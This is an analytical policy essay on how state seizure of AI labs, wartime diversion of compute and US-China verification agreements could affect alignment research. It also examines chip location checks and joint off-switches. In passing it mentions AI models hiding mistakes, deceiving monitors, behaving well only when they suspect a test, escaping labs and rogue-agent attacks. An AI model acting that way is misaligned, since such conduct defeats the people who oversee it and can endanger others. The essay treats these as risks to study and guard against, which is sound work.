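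When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Alignment researchers use the word differently, because a model could carry out every official policy and still cheat on its tests or hide its mistakes. If a state project judged its alignment team by how well the model obeyed officials, the team could meet that standard without fixing the more dangerous faults.

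Scientists on the Manhattan Project had no effective way to object to how the government used their work. In July 1945 Leo Szilard, chief physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, drafted a petition against dropping atomic bombs on Japan before the United States had published its terms and given Japan a chance to surrender. It gathered 69 signatures in Chicago and 67 at the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Military authorities stopped it at Oak Ridge, saying it revealed the existence of a usable bomb. General Leslie Groves, the project's director, made Szilard send the petition through official channels and passed it on only in August. An assistant to the secretary of war filed it as "Secret", and President Truman never saw it.

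Compartmentalization had also kept the number of signatures down, because many workers didn't know enough to have an opinion. Few of the signers continued in weapons work after the war. Many couldn't get a security clearance, and others still objected on moral grounds. Alignment researchers in a state project might conclude from this that they could easily lose their clearances.

The comparison is limited because Truman might have ignored the petition even if he had read it, and Szilard wasn't warning that the bomb would fail. Leaders have more reason to listen to a warning that their own weapon may turn on them, and the project did study whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. But evidence about alignment will often be less clear than that calculation was, so a researcher who thinks a model is probably hiding something will struggle to persuade officials who think China is about to overtake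 them.

### Publication and outside review

Researchers outside the project can find mistakes that its staff miss or would rather not report. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, its staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total testing the safeguards. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until it had taken steps to secure American systems, according to a report described in Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

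The American arrangements were hard to examine. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) found that many details of the new safety process were confidential. In October the government still hadn't published its framework, and Conner listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covered and whether it stopped labs from sharing models with other governments.

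The government's own testers may also be losing some independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, formally an independent division, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Informal reporting might just be a way to coordinate, but it would be more serious in a takeover, because the people who built a model and the people who tested it would both answer to the White House.

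A state project would probably publish less too. In June 1945 a group of Chicago scientists urged the government to demonstrate the atomic bomb before using it in war. The government classified their Franck Report top secret and released it only years later, according to CERN Courier. The committee behind the report later formed the core of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, founded in September 1945, so its members could argue in public only after the bombs had been dropped.

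Secrecy would do more harm to alignment research than it did to bomb design, because the United States did not want other countries to build better bombs but has an interest in their AI staying under control. If American researchers found a reliable way to stop models from deceiving their monitors and the government classified it, Chinese labs would keep training models without it, and a loss of control in China would endanger Americans too.

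### What state-run alignment research shows

Governments can employ good alignment researchers. *The Alignment Project*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the institute as having more than 100 technical staff, including senior former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute also has its own alignment team and priority access to top models. It achieved this partly by operating like a startup inside the government, with its own computing resources.

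The institute also pays for work elsewhere. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. The fund had over £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* gives the fund two aims: to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and to design systems that don't try. Those are central problems in alignment, and a company under pressure to ship products might not pay outsiders to work on them.

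But state support can be irregular. The February announcement promised a second round of grants that summer, but by August the project's website said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute still expected to offer other academic grants. Companies also provided some of the money, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

The institute is good evidence that alignment researchers will work for a government. It is weaker evidence that they would keep working after a takeover, because the institute doesn't own a frontier model, isn't competing to build one, and hired people who chose to join, whereas a seized lab's staff would have chosen a different employer. The institute also depends on labs and a foreign government for access, as the White House's request in September showed. A state could copy the British arrangement inside a national project by giving a separate public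 body permanent access to the models, its own budget and a director whom the project's leaders couldn't dismiss.

### The terms that would matter most

If a government took over a lab, the most valuable protection for alignment research would be a guaranteed minimum share of the lab's computing power. In the example above, a merged project that lost three months would need a share of about 13% to match the 240 units that two separate labs would have produced. The rule should measure this share in chip-hours, not money or staff, and cover the newest chips so that the alignment team doesn't end up with only old hardware. Auditors could check the logs of which jobs ran on which machines, but they would also need to read a sample of the projects, because officials could meet the target by relabelling other work as alignment.

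Existing alignment staff should also keep their access while investigators vet them, unless there is specific evidence against a person. The project could report how many of them had access to its most capable model the day before the takeover, and how many had it 30 and 90 days later. A fall from 50 people to 20 would show a serious loss even if the official size of the team hadn't changed.

The alignment team also needs the authority to pause a training run or a release long enough to investigate, and a way to send warnings without going through the project's managers. A congressional committee with cleared staff could receive each written objection and the decision that followed. If the team never used its authority, outsiders would struggle to tell why, since the models might be safe or the staff might be afraid. Inspectors could secretly plant a serious fault in a model and check whether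 the team's warning reached the committee intact.

The law could provide for outside review by giving named evaluators access before each major training run. It could also make publication of safety methods the default, with a fixed period for officials to object. Outsiders could then check compliance by counting the papers and asking the evaluators whether they had seen the newest model, without learning what the model could do.

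Resignations would be an early sign of whether the other terms were working. Capability and alignment researchers at the same lab would face the same disruption, pay and vetting rules, so if alignment researchers left at a much higher rate in the first few months, it would most likely be because they no longer thought they could do their jobs.

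## Whether a crisis would move AI research labour to military and cyber work

A government could badly damage alignment research without taking over a lab or causing its staff to leave. In a war or a wave of cyberattacks, it might suddenly want much more AI labour for military and cyber work. It could ask the labs for that work, pay for it, or use the Defense Production Act to have its orders filled first. Labs have few idle chips, so they would have to take computing power from other projects, and they might take it from alignment research because it brings in little revenue.

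### Why AI labour is easier to redirect than scientists

Moving human scientists to war work is slow. They have to agree, pass a security check, learn a new field, and often move house. The Radiation Laboratory at MIT, the main American centre for radar research in the Second World War, opened in late 1940 with a few dozen people and took until 1945 to reach nearly 4,000.

Operators can switch an AI model from designing tests for deception to looking for flaws in a navy's software on the same day. The model already has the skills for both, so they only have to change its instructions. Engineers can also reassign the chips within hours by saving a half-finished experiment, stopping it and giving its machines to another job. After such a switch, the alignment team would keep its staff and salaries while its experiments waited in a queue. Resignations would be an early warning after a takeover,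 but they might not come for months, because nobody would have asked the researchers to do anything they objected to.

Chips can also move between companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its competitor xAI, and part of a second site. Colossus 1 has as much computing power as about 300,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips.

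Secret work takes longer to start because it runs on separate networks, and officials must approve each model before it can run there. According to *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026), only three of the leading closed models were suitable for critical work on the secret and top-secret networks. A sudden military need would therefore fall on a few labs. Unclassified work, such as searching public software for flaws, could begin almost anywhere.

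### The Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The American military relied on the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines satellite images, drone footage and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

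Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, although President Trump had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products the day before the war began. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, as saying that xAI's model, Grok, helped forces hit 2,000 targets in four days. Stanley was supporting the government's attempt to dismiss a pollution lawsuit against xAI's power plant, so he had a reason to stress Grok's importance. If Maven can run more than one model, both accounts may be true.

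On the first day, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds that an internal review reportedly blamed cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web reported that Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The evidence supports calling AI a possible contributor, but not the sole cause.

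The war shows that the military's demand for AI is strong and will last. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) explains that in March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. The labs have also become more willing to meet this demand. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades companies on safety, noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications but have gradually reversed course since 2024.

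The xAI lawsuit also shows how widely the government defines military need. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued to stop xAI from running 27 gas turbines without permits. The Justice Department replied that Grok's availability was "a matter of paramount national security" and warned of harm from "limited reserve compute capability". Stanley argued that the Pentagon would suffer if xAI couldn't train better versions of Grok. Yet the turbine plant powers both Colossus sites, and xAI had just agreed to rent one of them to Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk. So the government was protecting AI capacity in general, including capacity that served a company it was trying to stop using. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reported that in October the government was still seeking a ruling that it could end the case.

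The war seems to have needed very little computing power by the labs' standards. Stanley disclosed that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day on the top-secret network. At the highest price Anthropic set for its most advanced model in April, $125 per million tokens, two billion tokens would cost $250,000 a day. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or about $109 million a day. Maven's use on that network would be about a quarter of 1% of this. The comparison leaves out other networks and any special training for military models, but those would have to be enormous to change this conclusion.

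Maven's users were also running finished models rather than assigning AI to military research. Nothing public indicates that any lab took chips or staff from alignment to support the war. Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres did remove some computing power, but no alignment team has reported losing work because of them.

### Project Glasswing and the rush to patch software

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic instead gave it to organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use. In June it extended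 the project to about 150 more organisations, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026).

By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 possible serious flaws in them. People had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

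The pressure to patch software extended well beyond Glasswing. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). One security executive told the newspaper that companies were installing emergency patches within hours, often without full testing. That month, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), among others. Officials found no sign of an attack or a common cause. But Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the NSA's outage on patching, though the agency itself mentioned only scheduled maintenance.

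Glasswing is the clearest case of a lab turning its best model to security work at short notice, but it used only a small part of Anthropic's resources. Epoch AI cites reports that the company would spend about $6 billion on computing in the second quarter, and the $100 million in credits is less than 2% of that. The real cost was probably lower, since Anthropic counts the credits at its own prices. Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether any of the chips or staff came from alignment teams, so Glasswing shows only that a diversion could happen quickly.

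In both cases AI produced more than people could use. By July the American commander in the region had reportedly told the White House that his list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, and software maintainers were asking for fewer bug reports. This limits how much AI labour is useful in a crisis, at least while people have to act on the results, but the limit may not last. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool that suggests fixes for companies' own code, users patched more than 2,100 flaws using a publicly available model. If AI could write, test and install patches on its own, a government could use far more chips for this work.

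Although a foreign attack makes more military AI look like the answer, an accident caused by a lab's own model can move research labour towards safety by making alignment look urgent. OpenAI moved resources to safety after the rogue-agent attacks of summer 2026.

### How governments have directed research before

The largest American precedent is the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which President Roosevelt created in June 1941 under the engineer Vannevar Bush. It reported directly to the president and closed at the end of 1947. Bush mostly left scientists in universities and companies and paid for their work through more than 2,000 contracts. The office supported radar, the mass production of penicillin, and a fuse that detonated shells near their targets.

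A government could run a crisis programme for AI in the same way, by giving contracts to frontier labs instead of seizing them. Bush's system diverted American research but also greatly enlarged it, with the gains going to work that could help win the war. In *Science, the Endless Frontier*, Bush's 1945 report to the president, an advisory committee warned that under pressure for quick results "applied research invariably drives out pure" unless deliberate policies protect it. Conceptual alignment research is exposed to the same pressure because its results are hard to measure and its main benefit would come with future systems.

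The Genesis Mission is a peacetime version of state direction. In November 2025, Trump issued an executive order for the Energy Department to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, where AI agents would test hypotheses and automate experiments. In the order, he compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. Its priority fields are advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among 24 organisations that soon agreed to take part.

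Alignment isn't one of those fields, but the mission doesn't necessarily compete with it. The platform is built around the government's own machines, so it mainly adds AI research labour that labs didn't have before. The mission could even help if the department made alignment one of its official challenges, which would take much less political effort than seizing a lab. The danger would come in a chip shortage, when officials would have to decide whose chips to borrow and would already have a list of national priorities that doesn't include alignment.

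### What a diversion would cost

Suppose a crisis begins halfway through a 12-month alignment window. In the simple model used throughout, the first six months yield 6 × 100 × 10%, or 60 units of alignment work. The government then diverts half of all AI research labour to military and cyber work. If alignment keeps 10% of what is left, the last six months yield 6 × 50 × 10%, or 30 units, and the total is 90 instead of 120.

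Labs might cut alignment first instead of spreading the loss evenly. If they cut it to 2% of the original labour, the last six months yield only 12 units and the total is 72. The table's last column shows the totals if effective labour doubles every four months.

| What happens after month 6 | First half | Second half | Total | Total with growing labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 60 | 60 | 120 | 280 |
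| Half of all labour leaves, shared evenly | 60 | 30 | 90 | 180 |
| Half leaves, and alignment falls to 2% | 60 | 12 | 72 | 120 |
| Half leaves, none of it from alignment | 60 | 60 | 120 | 280 |

With growing labour, the worst case loses 57% of the work instead of 40%, because the crisis takes the most productive months.

A crisis would also slow capability research, which might keep the window open longer. If capability advanced at half speed, the remaining six months would stretch to 12. An even cut would then lose no alignment work, since 12 months at 5 units a month would produce the remaining 60 units. Cutting alignment first would still leave a total of only 84. But Stanley's argument for xAI suggests that the Pentagon would want capability research protected, because it expects to need the next model too. If so, alignment and ordinary products would bear most of the loss, and the window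 would close on its original schedule.

A modest government demand for computing power may threaten alignment research more than these figures suggest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025 and used roughly half its computing power that year for research and training. If a tenth of that half went to alignment, to take an illustrative figure, alignment would have the equivalent of about 87,000 H100s, or 5% of the total. OpenAI could then meet a government order for 5% of its computing power by taking everything alignment had, without affecting customers.

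The government could run a lab's model on chips rented from cloud companies, since the five best-equipped labs probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI reports that the price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and it expects OpenAI and Anthropic to use a growing share of the world's supply. In one of its illustrations, their combined share rises from 20% to about 80% within five years. At that share, a large government order would be much more likely to displace a frontier lab's own work.

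### Whether the diverted work would help alignment anyway

Armies need AI systems that follow orders, report uncertainty and resist enemy tampering, and alignment researchers want much the same. Good cyber defence also protects model weights from theft. So some of the labour diverted to military and cyber work might still be doing alignment work.

Only a small share of the diverted labour would have to be useful for alignment to make up for the alignment work lost. Half of all AI research labour for six months is 300 units. If the loss is shared evenly, alignment loses 30 units, and it breaks even if 10% of the diverted labour is as useful for alignment as the work it replaced. If alignment is cut first, the figure is 16%. A defence ministry that used a sixth of its AI labour to find out whether its models deceive their operators could make up the whole loss.

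The Iran war gives little reason to expect this. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely performed as programmed. If analysts gave Maven an old record that described the school as a military building, a perfectly obedient model could still have recommended striking it. A better system might have warned that the record was out of date. But Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, says militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. He thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

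The military does face one of alignment's central problems, which is how people can supervise a system that works faster than they do. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Twenty teams working around the clock would each have had less than half an hour per target, although planners may have approved many of the targets before the war. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* concludes that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. Research on how to judge this would also help people who supervise automated AI research. In this war, though, the pressure to strike faster left analysts less time to question recommendations.

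Reliability on the battlefield is also only part of alignment. Commanders, like a lab's customers, might never notice that a model behaved well because it suspected a test, and success in the field could make them trust it more. A defence agency might keep what it learned about such faults secret.

Cyber defence has a better claim to the labour. Mythos Preview found a chain of flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, that let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. Fixing such flaws makes it harder for a spy to steal a model and for a model to break out of a lab. Several Glasswing partners also run the data centres that labs rent. This work lengthens the window for alignment research but does none of that research itself, so its value depends on how many months it adds. Under an even cut, recovering the 30 lost units would take three extra months if labour returned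 to normal, or six if it stayed at half. If alignment stayed at 2 units a month, recovering its 48 lost units would take two years.

Cyber work includes attack as well as defence. A model that finds a flaw can help someone exploit it, and AI is currently somewhat better at exploiting flaws than fixing them, according to Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University quoted by Grantham-Philips and colleagues. Google has also found attackers using AI to study security patches and work out which flaws the patches fix. A frightened government might well use its extra labour to break into a rival's systems. That would not protect American model weights, and any flaws the government kept secret for later use would stay open in American software too. More bug reports also do little for defence while thousands of known flaws await repair. Cyber work therefore overlaps with alignment,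 but probably too little to make up for a large diversion of labour unless someone plans for the overlap.

### What could be measured

Labs could publish how they divide their computing power among alignment, capabilities, security, products and work for governments. Outsiders can't work this out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch estimates the computing power each lab uses for research and for running its models, but it doesn't separate alignment from other research. The estimate of Anthropic's total at the end of 2025 ranges from about 842,000 to 1.7 million H100s, so an alignment programme of 60,000 chips could disappear without noticeably changing the estimate.

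Publications are a poor substitute for direct data on how labs divide their research labour. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* uses an AI model to sort the titles of labs' research by topic, and warns that comparisons between companies can mislead because they list their work so differently. Papers also appear months after the work is done, and a lab under military pressure might publish less even if its alignment team kept all its chips.

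Labs could easily test whether the events of 2026 took AI labour from alignment research, because they presumably still have records of which jobs ran on their machines. They could release the weekly chip-hours that alignment teams used around the start of the war on 28 February, Anthropic's launch of Glasswing on 7 April, and the rush to patch in November. If alignment use fell at several labs within days of one of these events, without a matching fall in capability work, that would be the first good evidence that a crisis had taken labour from alignment. If the figures stayed level, that would be reassuring only about crises as small as these.

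The Pentagon could publish its total token use each year. It has already disclosed one daily figure, to help xAI in court. An annual total would show whether military demand was approaching the size of a lab's research budget, without revealing any operation. Labs could also disclose their rules for which jobs lose machines first in a shortage. Disclosing them before a crisis would show what priority alignment research had while there was still time to change it.

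## Whether the United States and China could agree on limits first

An agreement between Washington and Beijing could hold back AI capability without anyone sabotaging a data centre or seizing a lab. By December 2026 the two governments were talking about AI again but had not agreed on any limits. They also had few proven ways to check whether the other side was complying with a limit.

### What the leaders agreed to in 2026

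The United States and China held their previous official dialogue on AI in May 2024. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without another. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume the dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected a "protocol" to keep hackers and criminal groups away from advanced models, according to Dawat Media 24's *Beijing calls for deeper US–China cooperation on AI governance*. An analyst quoted in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* thought officials would first try to agree on what a frontier model is.

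Xi's state visit in September produced a standing dialogue on AI and a hotline. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the same two items, using "AI" instead of "Super Intelligence". Neither passage defines an incident or limits what anyone may build. The two armed forces also promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

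Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert.

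The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account mentions Xi's call for human control but no such agreement (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). A rule about military operations would not stop labs from automating their research.

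The hotline could still be useful. If a lab's AI agents escaped and attacked foreign computers, a prompt warning might stop the victim from treating the accident as an act of war. But the hotline would help only if the other government answered. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, recommends a standing forum that draws on the two militaries' talks about safety at sea, and says such forums can last if meetings are regular and the agenda is narrow. Yet China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each government has agencies that can evaluate models and set thresholds.

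Efforts to include more countries have not bound the United States or China. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. Neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The position Trump took in Shenzhen makes American support unlikely.

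### Whether threats of force help

Hendrycks and Khoja think states would be slow to accept inspections without the pressure of deterrence. Cold War history partly supports this. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and within a year they had set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests. Fear of war got them to accept a ban that each could check from outside the other's territory, but it left out underground tests, largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

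AI limits would need inspections too, and threats of sabotage make those harder to accept, because a government could use a list of the other's data centres to choose targets. The 2026 talks began without either government publicly threatening to sabotage the other's AI. Their agenda was mostly accidents and criminals, which both sides fear. Threats therefore aren't needed to start talks, though talks without them may not lead to limits.

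Meanwhile, the United States was applying economic pressure. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The leaders still met, but Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they left the chip dispute unresolved. Bessent said China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it was building its own supply. If that continues, any limit will be harder to verify, since most available methods start with the chip.

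### Finding the chips

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) say chips are convenient to control, partly because they are hard to hide in large numbers. An agreement could therefore begin by locating the chips.

A chip can help prove its location. A server at a known site sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so if the exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. Several servers can narrow the area further. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's location from such delays, though customers could choose whether to install it. So the method already works for willing owners of recent chips, and is accurate enough to identify a country or region. It doesn't reveal what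 the chip is doing. It is also politically difficult, because Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over fears that its chips contained tracking and remote shutdown features.

Declarations can cover chips that don't report their own location. Each state lists its large data centres and how many chips each contains. The other state compares the list with satellite images, electricity use and sales records, then visits some of the sites. The main test is whether every chip delivered is accounted for. If suppliers have delivered a million chips to a country, and it declares 950,000 and proves it scrapped 30,000, 20,000 are missing.

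The importance of those missing chips depends on the limit. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, which gives these times for a hidden cluster to reach the draft limit and one a thousand times higher:

| Hidden H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
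|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | about 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 20,000 | 1.4 days | 4 years |

Under the lower limit, losing track of 2% of the country's chips would allow a violation within two days. The higher limit is much easier to enforce by counting chips, but it permits far more capable AI. Outside estimates of chip numbers are far too imprecise to enforce the lower limit, since Epoch AI's range for Anthropic alone spans more than 800,000 H100s. States would need suppliers' records, and China would hold the records for Chinese chips. Barnett and Scher also note that some AI chips may be in secret military facilities, which no government will readily open.

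### Inspecting without taking secrets

Inspectors have checked a rival's output without seeing inside its factories. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, Americans spent years outside the gate of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, examining what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A training run leaves no such visible product, so inspectors would have to check records instead. One proposed method works as follows:

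1. The lab declares the code, data and chips for a training run.
2. During the run, the chips or devices attached to their network regularly record a fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if the model does.
3. The lab keeps an encrypted copy of the model from each of those moments.
4. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, and a computer that both countries trust repeats the training for those intervals.
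5. The computer reveals only whether the results match the declaration.

Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the run. If a lab falsified 1% of the intervals and inspectors checked 300 at random, they would have a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified interval. But the method covers only the work the lab has recorded. Repeated runs can also differ slightly even when the lab is honest, and the two countries would have to build the trusted computer together.

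In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) review six largely independent ways to verify such agreements. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate monitoring devices and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the necessary technologies don't exist yet or have yet to survive serious attempts to defeat them. The approaches that rely on people could start soonest, though a Chinese engineer would take a great risk by reporting a violation. No two rival states have used the full verification procedure on a frontier model.

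### Joint off-switches

Under a joint off-switch, each chip would need a digital licence to keep running. The licence would expire after, say, 30 days, and renewing it would require signatures from both the US and Chinese governments. Either government could then stop a suspicious project by withholding its signature.

Engineers understand digital signatures and expiring licences well, but nobody has built a system of this kind for the world's AI chips. Existing chips would need changes or replacement. A government could misuse the switch to shut down a rival's hospitals and banks along with its AI labs, and a hacker who stole the keys might do the same. A safer version would cover only chips in declared training centres and require an inspection before a shutdown, except in an emergency.

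For now, governments can force shutdowns only in their own countries. The US Commerce Department in effect did this with two of Anthropic's models in June, but that gave Beijing no control.

### Four scenarios, and the case for an agreed halt

Barnett and Scher, who work on governance at MIRI, use "Off Switch" more broadly to mean the technology, laws and institutions that would let the world halt dangerous AI development if it decided to. They compare this scenario with three others and rate the risks of each.

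| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or other harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and a global halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project racing to superintelligence | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private labs | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They favour a halt mainly because they expect superintelligence to escape human control by default, and think that solving alignment may take decades. They ask governments to build the ability to halt, rather than to halt at once. People who doubt the danger from misaligned AI might also want that ability as protection against terrorism. A halt would start with any emergency, continue as a pause of months to years, and then become a moratorium that could last decades. If its lead were large enough, the United States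 might pause first to show that it was serious and gain time to negotiate.

Barnett and Scher consider a possible regime in which the threat of sabotage would slow AI, and they welcome more study of it. But they doubt it would be stable. Each state would need to see enough of its rival's projects and have enough power to stop them, and they think this might take so much coordination that the regime would come to resemble an Off Switch. This is a good argument for negotiating inspections directly, though it depends on governments agreeing to them.

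The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, and they assume that the halt works, which makes it look better than it may turn out to be. If one country secretly broke the halt, the risks could be much the same as those of a national project. The ranking also depends on how hard alignment is. Forethought, which puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, would have less reason to accept decades of delay.

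### Whether states would cheat

Barnett and Scher cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a partial precedent for banning a dangerous technology. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972, then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop biological weapons. This violation is a serious warning against trusting promises, but it is weaker evidence against verified limits because the convention had no inspections.

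A cheat would also have to work slowly. Suppose a country could reach superintelligence in one year using all its chips, but hides only 5% of them. If its methods did not improve, the secret project would take 20 years. If better methods cut the computing power needed by a factor of three each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, it would take about 25 months. If the halt halved that rate, to a factor of about 1.7 a year, it would take about 39 months. With a 50% chance of discovery each year, other countries would catch the 25-month project 76% of the time and the 39-month project 90% of the time.

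A country caught cheating early would have gained little. A year's work on 5% of the chips equals about 18 days' work on all of them, so an honest rival could restart its own research and probably catch up, unless the cheat had also found much better methods. The objection is therefore strongest against an agreement that covers chips but not research on methods. It is also strong late in a long halt, when small clusters have become dangerous. The agreement would need to specify in advance how to respond to a violation, such as by an immediate inspection followed by a cut in chip supplies. Otherwise governments might resort to sabotage or do nothing.

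### What alignment research would need from an agreement

An agreement would need to explicitly allow alignment research to continue and specify on which models. Higher limits are easier to verify by counting chips, so negotiators may be tempted to choose a limit that is too high to prevent recursive AI self-improvement.

An agreement should also reserve computing power for alignment research. In the simple model used throughout, if an agreement gives a 24-month window and monitoring takes 5% of AI research labour, the usual 10% alignment share yields 24 × 95 × 10%, or 228 units of alignment work. A rule that doubled the share to 20% would yield 456.

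Researchers would also need their sites protected from attack. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities each January since 1992, despite several armed clashes. The United States and China could make a similar promise for declared data centres that passed inspection. A site that refused inspectors would lose the protection, so labs would have a reason to cooperate. The two countries could still use sabotage, which Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on, but only against sites outside the agreement.

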